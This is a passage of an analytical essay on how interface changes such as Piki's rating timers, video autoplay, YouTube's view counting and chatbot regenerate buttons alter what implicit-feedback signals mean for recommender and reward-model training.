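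The 6-second group used the same timers that Piki had introduced in February 2021, but the song's weight was 0.15 in this group and 0.11 in the six months after the launch. The weight therefore differed by about 0.035 without any change in the timers. In the earlier comparison, it rose by 0.05 when Piki introduced the timers, so some of that rise may have come from changes in the users or the songs.

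The group sizes are also a little odd. Piki meant to put a quarter of users in the 6-second group, or 292 of the 1,168, but the group had 331. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in forty trials. This may be luck, or some users may be missing from the count for reasons related to the timers. Among users who took part, the wait did not seem to discourage rating, since the median user gave between 61 and 66 ratings in every group.

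### Consistent ratings and good recommendations

All these tests measure only whether ratings agree with one another. Shahout and colleagues had no measure of a song's quality independent of the rating buttons, so they couldn't check whether the ratings were right. They contrast this with a freelance marketplace where Nikhil Garg, a coauthor of the study, and Ramesh Johari could compare clients' ratings with whether those clients rehired the same freelancer. Piki needed a similar independent measure, such as how often users played a song after saving it.

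More agreement between users could be misleading. Each clip starts 40 seconds into the song, and a user deciding whether to wait for "like" has heard only a few seconds of it. The timers may therefore favour songs that are immediately catchy over songs that take longer to enjoy. Users would then agree more about which songs grab their attention, and the songs' weights would rise, even if the ratings had become worse evidence of what people want to hear again.

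It is also unclear whether more informative ratings lead to better recommendations. Shahout and colleagues simulated 100 users, whose true preferences they set, and 5,000 items, then trained a recommender on ratings distributed as in the trial. Users did best with the ratings from the shortest wait, which had been the least informative in the trial. In a second simulation with more extreme differences, the version with the most dislikes did best. Neither simulation settles the question, because the researchers gave every user the same rating habits and so left out the problem that the timers were supposed to solve.

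There is better evidence for collecting dislikes. Stoikov and Wen trained one recommender on likes alone, treating unheard songs as dislikes, and another on likes and actual dislikes. Users had liked 50% of the songs the first recommender chose and 60% of those the second chose. This result supports Piki's decision to require a rating for every clip, but it isn't evidence for or against the timers.

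Piki published its anonymised ratings, which is unusual for a company that sells such data. Shahout and colleagues do not report which delay the company kept after the trial. The app's incentives had changed by February 2025, when users could "invest" in songs and win up to $20 in weekly prizes, according to Product Hunt's *Piki* (2025). People with a stake in a song may rate it differently from people who are just listening.

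### Designing screens to produce better data

Piki made explicit judgments harder to give. In *Shaping Feedback Data in Recommender Systems*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2019) propose designing interfaces to improve *implicit* feedback. They argue that most research tries to improve what algorithms learn from logged feedback, when changing the interface could improve the feedback itself.

Their proposal draws on information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. People follow cues that seem promising and give up when the next piece of information takes too much effort to get. A designer can therefore change how much a page reveals about each item at first, or how much effort it takes to learn more.

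The film poster experiment, in which participants either clicked or hovered for details, tested both ideas. Schnabel and colleagues expected hovering to produce more feedback because it takes less effort, and it did. They also expected captions showing each film's year, genre and star rating to improve the quality of the feedback, because people would open fewer unsuitable films. They found no such improvement in how participants later rated the films.

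Removing the captions led to more hovers, but mainly short ones, which were poor evidence of interest. Participants rated films they had hovered over for less than half a second about as low as films they had never seen on the page. They also preferred having captions. A team that tried to maximise logged events might therefore remove information that users want and collect mostly noise.

Piki made likes harder to give to try to make each one more meaningful, while Schnabel and colleagues made film details easier to view and got more feedback events of about the same quality. Neither approach is always better. A system that already has plenty of data may benefit from fewer, more careful likes, but one that has only a few minutes to infer someone's preferences may need as many events as possible.

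Some interface changes can help both the user and the algorithm. In an earlier experiment, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues asked 60 people, mostly graduate students, to choose films with and without a shortlist where they could keep candidates (*Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance*, 2015). Fifty-two preferred having the shortlist. The shortlist also recorded which films they were seriously considering, so the number of films with some feedback rose from 2.75 to 5.71 per session.

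The researchers then trained a model on each session and tested how high it ranked the film the person finally chose against 99 others. Each session's score was 1 divided by that film's rank. The average score was 0.063 without the shortlist and 0.119 with it, compared with 0.052 for a random order. The test was offline, so participants never saw the resulting recommendations. But it links an interface change to better predictions of a choice people actually made, which the film-poster experiment did not test.

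The same idea is now spreading to AI systems that learn from human judgments. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of giving feedback on text summaries or edited photos, with 360 participants. They recommend letting people rank several options and show how far apart the options are, although ranking more options took longer. In a note added in 2026, the first author argues that measuring preferences is an interface problem before it is a modelling problem, including when developers train AI models on human feedback. *Feedback by Design* (2026) studies why people struggle to give chatbots useful feedback and proposes interface aids.

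A company can also change how it interprets ratings without changing the interface, which is a form of *recalibration*. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (Stoikov, Borzillo and Raub, 2024) tried this with 4.7 million Yelp restaurant reviews. As on Piki, a rating depended more on the reviewer's average than on the restaurant's, with weights of 0.66 and 0.42. However, the reviewer's average included the rating being predicted, which exaggerates the weight of that average, especially for people with few reviews.

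They then ranked restaurants using samples of 20 ratings from either picky or generous reviewers. Picky reviewers correctly identified 59% of the restaurants with an overall score of 4.5, compared with 49% for generous ones. The overall score is an average of Yelp ratings, so the test shows that picky reviewers are better at predicting that average but doesn't show that they judge food better.

This method depends on knowing how generously each person usually rates, and an interface change can make that knowledge out of date. After Piki added the timers, users' past averages predicted their new ones less well. A company using this method would have to estimate each user's habits again after changing the buttons.

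## Autoplay and the meaning of a video view

Unlike Piki's timers, which made it harder to like a song, Facebook's autoplay made it easier to "watch" a video, because a play no longer needed a click or tap. Facebook began its first test on 12 September 2013, according to The Next Web's *Facebook testing feature on its mobile apps that auto-plays directly uploaded videos* (2013). Some videos in the phone app's News Feed, the main stream of posts, started silently as they came into view. Users could tap for sound and full screen or scroll past, as Mayes (2013) explained in *An Easier Way to Watch Video*, Facebook's announcement of the test.

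Poynter (2013) reported that by mid-December Facebook had rolled out autoplay to all users for videos uploaded directly to the site. The company was also starting to test it on advertisements. Facebook's *Testing a New Way to Watch Promoted Videos in News Feed* (2013) reports that views, likes, shares and comments rose by more than 10% in the first three months. Likes, shares and comments still took a deliberate action, so autoplay probably did more than inflate the number of plays. But Facebook gave a single figure for all four, and did not say how it counted a view or whether it had assigned users to the test at random.

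Until June 2014, Facebook ranked directly uploaded videos by likes, comments and shares. Welch and Zhang (2014) then announced in *Showing Better Videos* that the ranking would also consider whether someone had watched a video and for how long. They wrote that videos "people choose to watch" would reach more people, although by then, with autoplay, people often made that choice just by not scrolling away.

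Facebook was already counting views before it introduced autoplay, so autoplay changed what a counted view meant. Facebook began using watching as a signal for ranking uploaded videos only after autoplay had arrived, so that signal's meaning did not shift in 2013. But because of autoplay, watching was weaker evidence from the start than a deliberate play would have been.

Facebook also showed more video near the top of their feeds to people who tended to watch more of it. Someone who scrolled slowly could therefore get more videos without asking for any, and each new video was another chance to record a watch.

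### From four to eight billion views

In April 2015 Facebook announced that its users watched four billion videos a day, and by November the figure was eight billion. In the Fortune article *Facebook video is huge and growing like crazy*, Griffith (2015) attributed the growth to autoplay and to Facebook's decision to favour videos in the News Feed. One manager of online creators told the magazine that creators with over a million fans reached an average of 35% of their audience with a video, 14% with a photo and 4% with a text update.

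Griffith wrote that Facebook had launched autoplay "last year", but Facebook's own posts date it to 2013. The earlier date weakens autoplay as an explanation for the doubling, because it was already in place when Facebook announced the four billion figure. Autoplay could still have amplified the effect of showing more videos, since it makes each extra video in the feed add a view whenever someone lingers on it, rather than only when someone decides to play it. Facebook did not publish a breakdown of the growth, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

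Facebook counted a view once a video had played for three seconds. Eight billion daily views across Facebook's 1.55 billion monthly users is about five views per person, which guarantees only about 15 seconds of playback each per day. People watched many videos for longer, but the view count didn't show how many. Griffith called the count a "vanity metric" and noted that YouTube, which had complained about the comparison, required 30 seconds of playback for a view.

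Facebook also had a separate problem with its video figures. In 2016 it admitted that it had overstated to advertisers the average time people spent watching their video ads. Fortune's *Facebook Pledges More Transparency About Video Ads* (2016) reports that Facebook responded by starting a blog for corrections to its data. Correcting the average does not clarify what a view means, because even an accurate count of three-second plays includes people who only paused while scrolling.

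### Signals that need a tap

In 2015, Facebook began using more actions to rank videos, including turning on the sound, opening a video in full screen and switching to high definition. The Next Web's *Facebook’s News Feed now ranks videos based on your volume levels* (2015) dates the change to 29 June. Wang and Zhuo, in *Taking into Account More Actions on Videos*, wrote that Facebook would infer from such actions that a user liked the video and would show that user similar ones.

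Turning on the sound, switching to full screen and choosing high definition all take more intent than an automatic start because the user has to act. Autoplay starts a silent video whether or not the user is interested. Turning on the sound takes a tap and may disturb people nearby, so it indicated interest roughly as pressing play had before autoplay. Full screen hides the rest of the feed, which is little use to someone about to scroll on. High definition is mainly useful to someone who expects to keep watching.

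Not taking these actions is much weaker evidence about a viewer's interest than taking them. Someone reading the subtitles on a train may enjoy a whole video without turning on the sound. The actions can also overlap. In the original 2013 design, a single tap turned on the sound and opened full screen, so a system that treated the two as independent evidence would have counted one decision twice.

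Wang and Zhuo explained the change by citing surveys in which people said they enjoyed many videos without wanting to like, comment on or share them. Their example was an informative video from a nonprofit organisation, which a viewer may be glad to have seen but not want to share. Facebook did not present the change as a fix for autoplay.

Autoplay probably made the new signals more useful, since turning on the sound is informative only if videos start muted. But Facebook might have wanted more signals even without autoplay. Earlier that month, it had started using the time people spent on posts of all kinds, and Digiday's *Facebook tweaks how it decides which videos to show you* described both changes as part of a move away from likes, comments and shares.

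The surveys were a possible anchor measure for Facebook. Wang and Zhuo wrote that the company had "learned" that the new actions were good signs of interest, but they did not say how strongly each one predicted people's survey answers or how much weight each received.

On 26 January 2017 Facebook adjusted another signal, the percentage of a video that a person watched. *Updating How We Account For Video Completion Rates* (Bapna and Park, 2017) announced that a high percentage would count for more the longer the video was, because finishing a long video is a bigger commitment. Bapna and Park describe a change in the weight of an existing signal, although The Next Web's *Facebook announces News Feed change to surface more relevant videos* (2017) reported the signal as new.

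A user can watch a large part of a video without tapping, but has to keep choosing it over the rest of the feed. The share watched is a much weaker sign of interest for a short video, because three seconds of automatic playback is 30% of a ten-second clip and 1% of a five-minute one. Giving more weight to completion of longer videos therefore also reduces the relative value of playback the user never asked for, whether or not Facebook intended this.

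Facebook's stated aim was to avoid penalising longer videos. But MediaPost's *Facebook Now Favoring Videos With Higher Completion Rates* (2017) quotes a Recode reporter who said that autoplay and credit for a three-second view had together led publishers to make videos that grab attention immediately. If so, autoplay changed the videos as well as how people watched them, which made a three-second view even weaker evidence.

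### When the sound came on by itself

Facebook most clearly changed the meaning of a ranking signal a few weeks after Bapna and Park listed "whether people choose to turn on sound" among the signals it used. In February 2017, *New Ways to Watch Facebook Video* (Sittler and Li, 2017) announced that videos in the News Feed would start with sound unless the phone was on silent or the user had changed a setting. Facebook had tested the change and was introducing it gradually.

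Once Facebook turned sound on by default, users who wanted sound often had nothing to tap. If Facebook's log recorded only taps to turn the sound on, those taps would have become rarer among people who enjoyed the video. If it recorded whether the sound was on, that would have become common even among people who did not care about the video. In the test, viewers left the sound on 70% of the time, according to MarTech's *Facebook turns sound on by default in videos, debuts TV apps*, but this does not mean that they liked 70% of the videos. Turning the sound off, meanwhile, had become a possible sign of dislike.

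The interface change is documented, but its effect on ranking is inferred. Facebook did not disclose which version of the event it logged, or whether it reduced the signal's weight when the default changed. Sittler and Li reported "positive feedback" on the new sound setting and did not mention ranking.

More recent descriptions suggest that Facebook's systems have some information about how a video started playing. According to *Facebook Video AI system*, last updated in March 2025 by Meta, Facebook's parent company, the system predicts how long a person will watch a video partly from how many earlier videos "advanced automatically" in that person's feed. Meta does not explain how those automatic videos affect the prediction. The system also predicts whether the person will watch for more than 30 seconds, ten times the old threshold for a view. *Facebook Feed AI system*, which Meta updated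 in June 2026, also lists watches of more than 30 seconds. Neither description mentions turning on the sound, but each covers only some of the signals in use.

### Turning autoplay off on Netflix

None of Facebook's announcements showed how much people would have watched without autoplay. Brennan Schaffner, Marshini Chetty and colleagues at the University of Chicago measured this on Netflix in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). Netflix shows a button for the next episode as the current one nears its end. With autoplay on, the next episode starts after five seconds if the viewer does nothing, while with autoplay off, the viewer must press the button.

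The researchers recruited regular Netflix users in the United States who had never turned autoplay off. They randomly assigned some to turn it off and the others to leave it on, and analysed data from 38 people in each group. A browser extension checked the setting throughout the study, which lasted between 10 and 17 days in the summer of 2023. Afterwards, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, so that each person's viewing during the study could be compared with their viewing in the previous six months.

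Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions that averaged 56 minutes. Turning autoplay off shortened sessions by 17.6 minutes and reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes, relative to the group that kept it on. Gaps between videos within a session grew by about 24 seconds. The time between sessions did not change significantly, so people did not clearly make up for the shorter sessions by coming back sooner.

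The session result is easier to interpret than the daily one. Sessions stayed about the same length in the group with autoplay and became shorter in the group without it. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, but by less among people who had turned autoplay off. Schaffner and colleagues suggest that taking part made everyone think about Netflix more. People may have reacted to that very differently, and with only 38 people in a group, a few strong reactions could noticeably change the 21-minute estimate.

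The researchers also removed some people who did not turn autoplay off when asked. Nobody in the other group had to change a setting, so removing these people may have made the groups less alike. If they were the people most attached to autoplay, the study could have missed some of the largest effects, or some viewers who would have pressed the button every time.

Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats watch time as a simple measure of preference. With the same people and the same catalogue, a typical session would have been nearly a third shorter if viewers had needed to press a button to start the next episode.

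But the experiment did not measure how the meaning of watching changed. That would require comparing how much autoplay extends viewing when people value what comes next with how much it does when they don't. Schaffner and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had enjoyed particular episodes. The lost 17.6 minutes might have been mostly episodes that people would not have missed, or mostly good ones that they didn't make the effort to start.

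Participants' comments fit both possibilities. One did not want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote and start the next episode. Another became more aware of how many episodes had played and often did not start the next one while busy with something else. After the study, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. Several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep, and the records do not show whether a viewer was asleep or paying attention.

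Autoplay may also favour some titles over others, which matters more for a recommender than a general rise in viewing. When an episode of a series ends, autoplay can start the next one, but after a film or the last available episode, Netflix often plays promotional material instead. A recommender that learns from total minutes watched might therefore overestimate how much people prefer long series to films. The experiment did not test this. The researchers considered whether autoplay affected viewing of Netflix's Top 10 titles, but these made up too little of the viewing for a useful comparison.

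A follow-up could measure the meaning of a view directly by asking participants the next day whether they were glad they had watched a randomly chosen episode. With enough answers from people with and without autoplay, researchers could estimate both likelihoods. The follow-up would also need to last longer, because people who have just lost autoplay may behave differently after a few months.

### What counts as a view

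The number of views in the Netflix records also depends heavily on what counts as a view. Trailers, clips and other promotional videos accounted for 46% of all playback records but less than 2% of viewing time. Many played automatically, and they lasted about 13 seconds on average. Counting every record as a view would give a total almost twice as large as counting only films and episodes.

YouTube has moved its public view count in that direction for Shorts, its vertical videos of up to three minutes. It used to count a view only after a minimum playing time, but since 31 March 2025 it has counted every start and every replay, according to its help page. PPC Land (2025) reported that the company said creators who post on several platforms wanted a fuller picture of how their videos performed.

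On 24 August 2026, YouTube extended the rule to all its formats. A view now counts from the first frame, even if the video starts automatically on the home page or when someone moves the mouse over its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026, *What are 'Engaged' Views on YouTube?*).

| Service and period | What counts as a view |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2015 | Three seconds of playback, including automatic playback |
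| YouTube, 2015, according to Fortune | 30 seconds |
| YouTube Shorts, before 31 March 2025 | A minimum number of seconds |
| YouTube Shorts, since 31 March 2025 | Any start or replay |
| All YouTube formats, since 24 August 2026 | The first frame, including automatic previews |

YouTube changed how it counts views on 24 August, but not how videos play. A jump in a creator's views that day is therefore not evidence that viewers behaved differently. Because the metric is still called a "view", anyone who compares July with September without knowing about the change will mistake the effect of the new counting rule for growth in viewing.

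YouTube avoided much of the possible damage by keeping the old count under a new name, "engaged views." An engaged view requires a click or playback beyond the first few seconds, although YouTube does not give the exact number. Creators' pay and most of YouTube's own statistics still depend on this stricter count. The case shows how a company can change a public number while keeping a consistent record for other purposes. It does not show a recommender learning from weaker evidence, because YouTube says its recommendations have not changed.

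### Correcting watch time

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation* that clicks are no longer a reliable sign of interest when videos play in a continuous stream. Recommenders now usually use watch time instead, but it depends heavily on the video's length.

A common training method makes this worse, as Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*. The method weights each watched video by the time the person spent on it, so one 60-second watch counts as much as four 15-second watches. Long videos tend to get longer watch times and therefore have more influence on what the model learns, even when people enjoy short ones just as much.

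One way to correct this is to compare videos only with others of similar length. *Relative Advantage Debiasing* goes further by comparing each watch time with two sets of records, one for the video and one for the user. The full title is *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025). Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone watches 18 seconds of a 20-second clip and 60 seconds of a five-minute talk. The correction works as follows:

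1. Collect all users' watch times for the clip and find where 18 seconds falls among them. If it is longer than 35% of them, the watch gets a score of 35. Most people let the clip finish, so leaving two seconds early is a slightly bad sign.
2. Do the same for the talk. Most people leave it within a few seconds, so 60 seconds is longer than 80% of the watch times and gets a score of 80.
3. Collect this user's own watch times for all videos and find where 18 and 60 seconds fall among those. This accounts for the fact that some people linger on everything.
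4. Train the recommender on these relative positions in place of the raw seconds.

| Invented figures | 20-second clip | Five-minute talk |
|---|---|---|
| Time watched | 18 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Share of the video watched | 90% | 20% |
| Position among all watches of the video | 35 | 80 |
| Position among all the user's watches | 50 | 85 |

Comparing this user with other viewers of each video suggests that they preferred the talk, since they stayed with it much longer than most people do. The percentage watched alone would make the clip look like the clear favourite.

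Both comparisons are necessary. Positions within a video always average about 50, whether people love it or hate it, so they can show who liked the video more than others did but not which video is better. Positions within a user's history allow comparisons between videos, but they still tend to favour long ones.

This method removes some effects of autoplay. If autoplay added three seconds to every watch, nobody's position would change. But if it adds an hour for people who have fallen asleep and nothing for people who are paying attention, the sleeping viewers move to the top. Relative positions cannot correct an effect that is larger for people who do not value the video, and that kind of effect would weaken watch time as evidence the most.

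Ranking automatic and deliberate plays together causes another problem. If most people reach a video through autoplay and a few search for it and click, the searchers will probably rank high for that video, as they should. But ranking high is much harder for a video that people reach only by searching, because each viewer is compared with other searchers. A team could calculate positions separately for automatic and deliberate starts if its log records how each play began. It would still need other evidence to decide how much a high position in each group is worth.

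*Leveraging Watch-time Feedback for Short-Video Recommendations* (2023) corrects the training labels without changing the model itself, and *DADF* (2026) continues the work on predicting watch time with less bias. These methods can be useful even if the interface stays the same. However, as with Koren's predictions of Netflix stars, predicting watch time more accurately does not show that watch time reflects what people value.

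### An off switch or a new default

European regulators may soon change autoplay for reasons unrelated to data quality. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The features concerned included autoplay, infinite scroll, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, 2026). In July it also issued preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over addictive design, according to Tech Policy Press.

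Two non-binding EU proposals would change the default for children. In 2025 a European Parliament committee called for platforms to disable the most addictive features by default for minors, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). In July 2026 an expert panel appointed by the European Commission recommended that platforms use child-friendly default settings and restrict autoplay for minors, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of an Austrian workers' organisation.

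The Commission has since proposed two laws. The KIDS Act, announced in September 2026, would set a minimum age of 15 for opening a social media account, with restricted accounts under a parent's control for children aged 13 to 15. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both proposals still need the approval of Parliament and the member states. The Digital Fairness Act would apply 12 months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

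News reports describe the Digital Fairness Act as giving users an "off switch" for addictive features (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*) or a right to disable them (Kitson, 2026, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*). Letting users turn these features off is a much smaller change than having them off by default. Facebook already let users disable autoplay in 2015, and its product director Adam Mosseri said that only "a very small percentage" had done so (Griffith, 2015, *Facebook’s video push has two weak spots*).

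Low use of an off switch is weak evidence that people like autoplay, since they may keep a default because they don't know about the setting or never get round to changing it. Before the Netflix study began, 62% of participants disagreed that they liked videos to play automatically, though all of them had autoplay on.

An off switch would change a recommender's data only for the small, unusual group of users who care enough to change a setting. Turning autoplay off by default for minors would have a larger effect. A teenager who continued to the next video would usually have chosen it, while an adult might just have left the phone playing. A model that treated both views the same would underestimate how much the teenager liked the video or overestimate how much the adult did.

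The KIDS Act would limit children's restricted accounts to an hour a day, according to Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. This would make watch time even harder to interpret, because a child who stops halfway through a video may have lost interest or run out of time. Unless the platform records when the limit ended a session, its recommender could learn that children dislike whatever they were watching at the end of the hour.

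## Regenerate buttons and rephrased requests in chat assistants

In a chat assistant, the closest equivalent to skipping a video is asking for a different answer. Most assistants have a button for this, labelled "Regenerate", "Retry" or "Try again", and users can also rephrase the request. Both actions look useful as implicit feedback, since a user who is happy with an answer would seem to have little reason to ask again. In 2023, Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, described a training system based on this idea.

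### Treating every retry as a complaint

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, gave each reply in the app's logs a label, *y*:

- y = 0 if the user regenerated the reply at least once
- y = 1 otherwise

They assumed that people regenerate replies they are not satisfied with, so a regenerated reply was bad and every other reply was reasonable.

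Chai Research reported on its blog that the rule gave it 14 million retries a day to learn from, since the app served over 70 million replies a day and users retried about 20% of them. Users gave star ratings to only 1% of replies, and those ratings varied little, since 84.3% were the maximum of four stars.

Irvine and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model that predicted from the end of a conversation whether the user would retry the latest reply. They left the chatbot itself unchanged. For each user message, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, usually four, and the app displayed the one that the reward model scored highest.

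They also tried a label based on whether the conversation continued, which in its simplest form marks the last reply as bad and all earlier ones as good. In A/B tests of reward models trained on 12 million examples, the continuation label made conversations 50.9% longer on average, and the retry label made them 20.6% longer. The continuation label had an advantage in this comparison because it rewards almost exactly what the test measured.

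The order reversed when the researchers measured how many users came back. They assigned new users to one of three reward models or to a group with none, and followed them for 30 days. The figures below are changes relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
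| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so 30.3% could mean a rise from 10 to 13 returning users per hundred. Irvine and colleagues did not publish the underlying rates. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, which is small enough to suggest that the retry label beat the continuation label, but too large to show that combining the two beat the retry label alone.

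Retries therefore contained useful information about what brought people back, even if some were not complaints. A noisy label can still help choose among four replies, as long as people retry bad replies more often than good ones. Oddly, the model trained to avoid retries did not reduce them any more than the model trained on continuation did, so its advantage in retention must have come from something other than a larger drop in retries.

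The two labels may work well together because each misses different failures. Someone who deletes the app after a terrible reply never presses retry, so the retry rule labels that reply as good. The continuation rule labels it as bad, but it also labels a reply as bad when the user stops only because they have to get off a train.

Chai also ended some conversations by limiting users who did not pay to 70 messages a day, and its data has a visible spike in conversations of that length. Unless those users resumed the same conversation later, the continuation rule would have marked down the bot's last reply because of the limit. Conversations also became 3.0% shorter when Irvine and colleagues delayed replies by one second, and 6.1% shorter when they delayed them by two.

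Irvine and colleagues compared only groups that used the app at the same time. Their reasons included the platform's growth and, for the retention tests, changes in the user interface. This is a good precaution because a new button or layout then affects both groups.

It does not protect the labels, however, because Chai sampled its training data from different dates. If the retry button became easier to find between two of those dates, the reward model learned from retries that meant different things. Chai shows how an interface can determine what a signal means, but it is not a documented case of that meaning shifting, because Irvine and colleagues did not say what had changed in the interface.

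### Other reasons to regenerate

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT error messages* suggests clicking "Regenerate" when ChatGPT fails to produce an answer, so users may regenerate for a reason unrelated to answer quality.

Other people regenerate because they want a choice. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, ZhurinovBeket described using the button to make several versions of an answer and pick the best. If someone did this with four drafts, Chai's rule would label the first three bad and the last one good, even if the user preferred the first.

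A retry can also be a request for a different style or model. Dartmouth's user guide *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with the options "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". AI Design Patterns' *Response Refinement*, an undated description of ChatGPT's menu, lists two more, "Search the web" and "Think longer". According to *Retrying with a Different Model*, the study tool Scholarly lets users retry with a different model, keep both answers and switch between them.

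Menus like these can make feedback clearer, because a user who picks "More concise" instead of "Try again" has said what to change. But the extra information is lost if the log records every choice as a retry. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes a scheme for labelling messages to chatbots that keeps such categories separate, with one tag for requests to regenerate an answer and another for explicit criticism.

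### "Was this response better or worse?"

ChatGPT used to show the question "Was this response better or worse?" after regenerating an answer. This could have cleared up much of the ambiguity by having users compare the two answers explicitly. But in forum posts from around 2023, users complained that the question also appeared when they had never seen the first answer.

*Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, by a self-described senior developer, describes regenerating an answer after a network failure. The developer pointed out that when users are then asked whether the new answer is better, "better" could refer to its speed or its content, and argued that after a failure people would naturally think of speed. They suggested that OpenAI either stop asking after network errors or say that the question is about content.

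Two other users had the same problem. *Extend* describes often regenerating GPT-4's answers because of server trouble, which left only an error message to compare with the new answer, and asks for an "other" option. *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*, apparently a later post, by Ibrahim, suggests a button for reporting that the first reply had an error. By then, the choices included "the same", but that doesn't help someone who has only one answer to judge.

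If a user clicks "better" only because the second attempt produced an answer and the first didn't, the effect on the training data probably depends on where the failure happened. If the server failed before writing anything, an engineer can easily remove the comparison, because the first answer is blank. If the user's connection dropped, the server may have stored a complete first answer. The log would then look the same as a real preference for the second text, and a model could be trained on it even though the user never compared the two.

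A few users' reports do not show how common the problem was. OpenAI has not said how it handled such answers, and it may have filtered them out. The posts show that the same click on the same question can mean different things depending on what was on the screen just before. They don't describe a change in the question over time.

ChatGPT has also asked users to choose between two answers displayed together, which avoids the problem of the hidden answer. But in *Stupid Feature*, a user complained of having to choose between two nearly identical answers, and sometimes between two wrong ones. Choosing the less bad of two wrong answers still expresses a preference, but the click doesn't record that both were wrong.

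### A retry button that keeps changing

The controls around ChatGPT's retry button have changed several times since those complaints. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which automatically chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. A few days later, it let users choose for themselves. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* reported that users could also hover over "Regenerate" to see which model had written an answer. This gave people a new reason to retry, since someone who saw that the fast model had answered might want the slower one's answer.

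OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record two further changes. Since September 2025, users have been able to branch a conversation into a new chat to explore another direction without losing the original. On 17 March 2026, OpenAI simplified the retry menu to make it easier to regenerate an answer with its Thinking or Pro models. Some curious users may have started branching instead of retrying, and people who wanted a more powerful model probably started using the retry menu more.

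ChatGPT used to show arrows and a count such as "2/3" beside a regenerated answer, which let users return to earlier versions. In early 2026, users reported in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)* that the arrows had disappeared. OpenAI never announced this change, though it may have affected the meaning of a retry more than any other.

It is unclear whether this was deliberate. One user in that thread wrote that OpenAI's support staff could still see the arrows, which suggested a fault. *Support Can't Restore 1/2 Version Arrows* quotes support as saying that the arrows were not available to affected accounts, although other accounts still had them. In *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, a user described the arrows disappearing, returning and disappearing again. *Urgent regression* (2026) reports that the arrows were still coming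 and going with page reloads on 21 August.

Without the arrows, a user who retries may lose the first answer. Like Piki's wait before "like", this risk deters some users more than others. Here it mainly deters those who were happy with the answer and only curious about alternatives. The table shows how this might affect 1,000 answers, of which users valued 700.

| Invented figures | Earlier answer kept | Earlier answer lost |
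|---|---|---|
| Retries of the 700 answers users valued | 70 (10%) | 21 (3%) |
| Retries of the 300 answers they did not value | 120 (40%) | 105 (35%) |
| All retries | 190 | 126 |
| Share of retries that follow an answer the user did not value | 63% | 83% |

Retries fall by a third in this example even though the answers are equally good in both columns, so a team could easily mistake the drop for an improvement. Each retry has also become stronger evidence of a bad answer. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to check whether anything like this happened. Some accounts kept the arrows while others lost them, so OpenAI could compare the two groups as a natural experiment if it knows why the accounts differed.

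Losing earlier answers may also have led some users to type retry requests instead of pressing the button. Someone who replied to ZhurinovBeket on the forum recommended typing "regenerate" as a new message, since this leaves the old answer visible. A count of button presses would miss that request, and a system that searches messages for complaints might wrongly label it as a complaint.

Users and companies have proposed designs that would make the log easier to interpret. *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web* proposes a separate "Create alternate version" option for curious users. *Manual Retry for Duo Chat Responses*, a specification from the software company GitLab for its coding assistant, calls for keeping every attempt, giving each its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and displaying a message when a retry fails. When the user continues the conversation,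 the assistant receives only the version on the screen. A log built on this design could separate failed connections from rejected answers and record which version the user chose to continue from.

OpenAI has published little about what it learns from retries. The *GPT-5 system card* states that OpenAI continuously trained the router, which chooses a model for each request, on signals that included "when users switch models" and how often users preferred a response. OpenAI did not say whether regenerating an answer with another model counted as a switch. If it did, the menu change in March 2026 could have altered the meaning of that signal by making switches easier.

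OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says the company may train on conversations from individual users who have not opted out. It does not mention retries, so it is not public whether OpenAI uses clicks on "Try again" in training or, if it does, whether they count for or against an answer.

### Rephrased requests in Adobe Express

Typing a rephrased request gives more information than pressing a button, but the user's reasons can be just as unclear. The online design tool Adobe Express is a useful comparison because its users can search a gallery of templates or ask an AI assistant for a design, and both use the same search system. *When Agentic Retrieval Fails Silently* (Liang, Agarwal and Cheruku, 2027) analysed how people used the two in August 2026.

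In the gallery, someone might search for "birthday invitation", look through 40 templates and click one. If none of them suits, they try different words, so a second search is a fairly good sign that the first one failed. In the assistant, the software reads the search results, picks a template and builds a design from it. The user never sees the other 39 templates and may have nothing to click.

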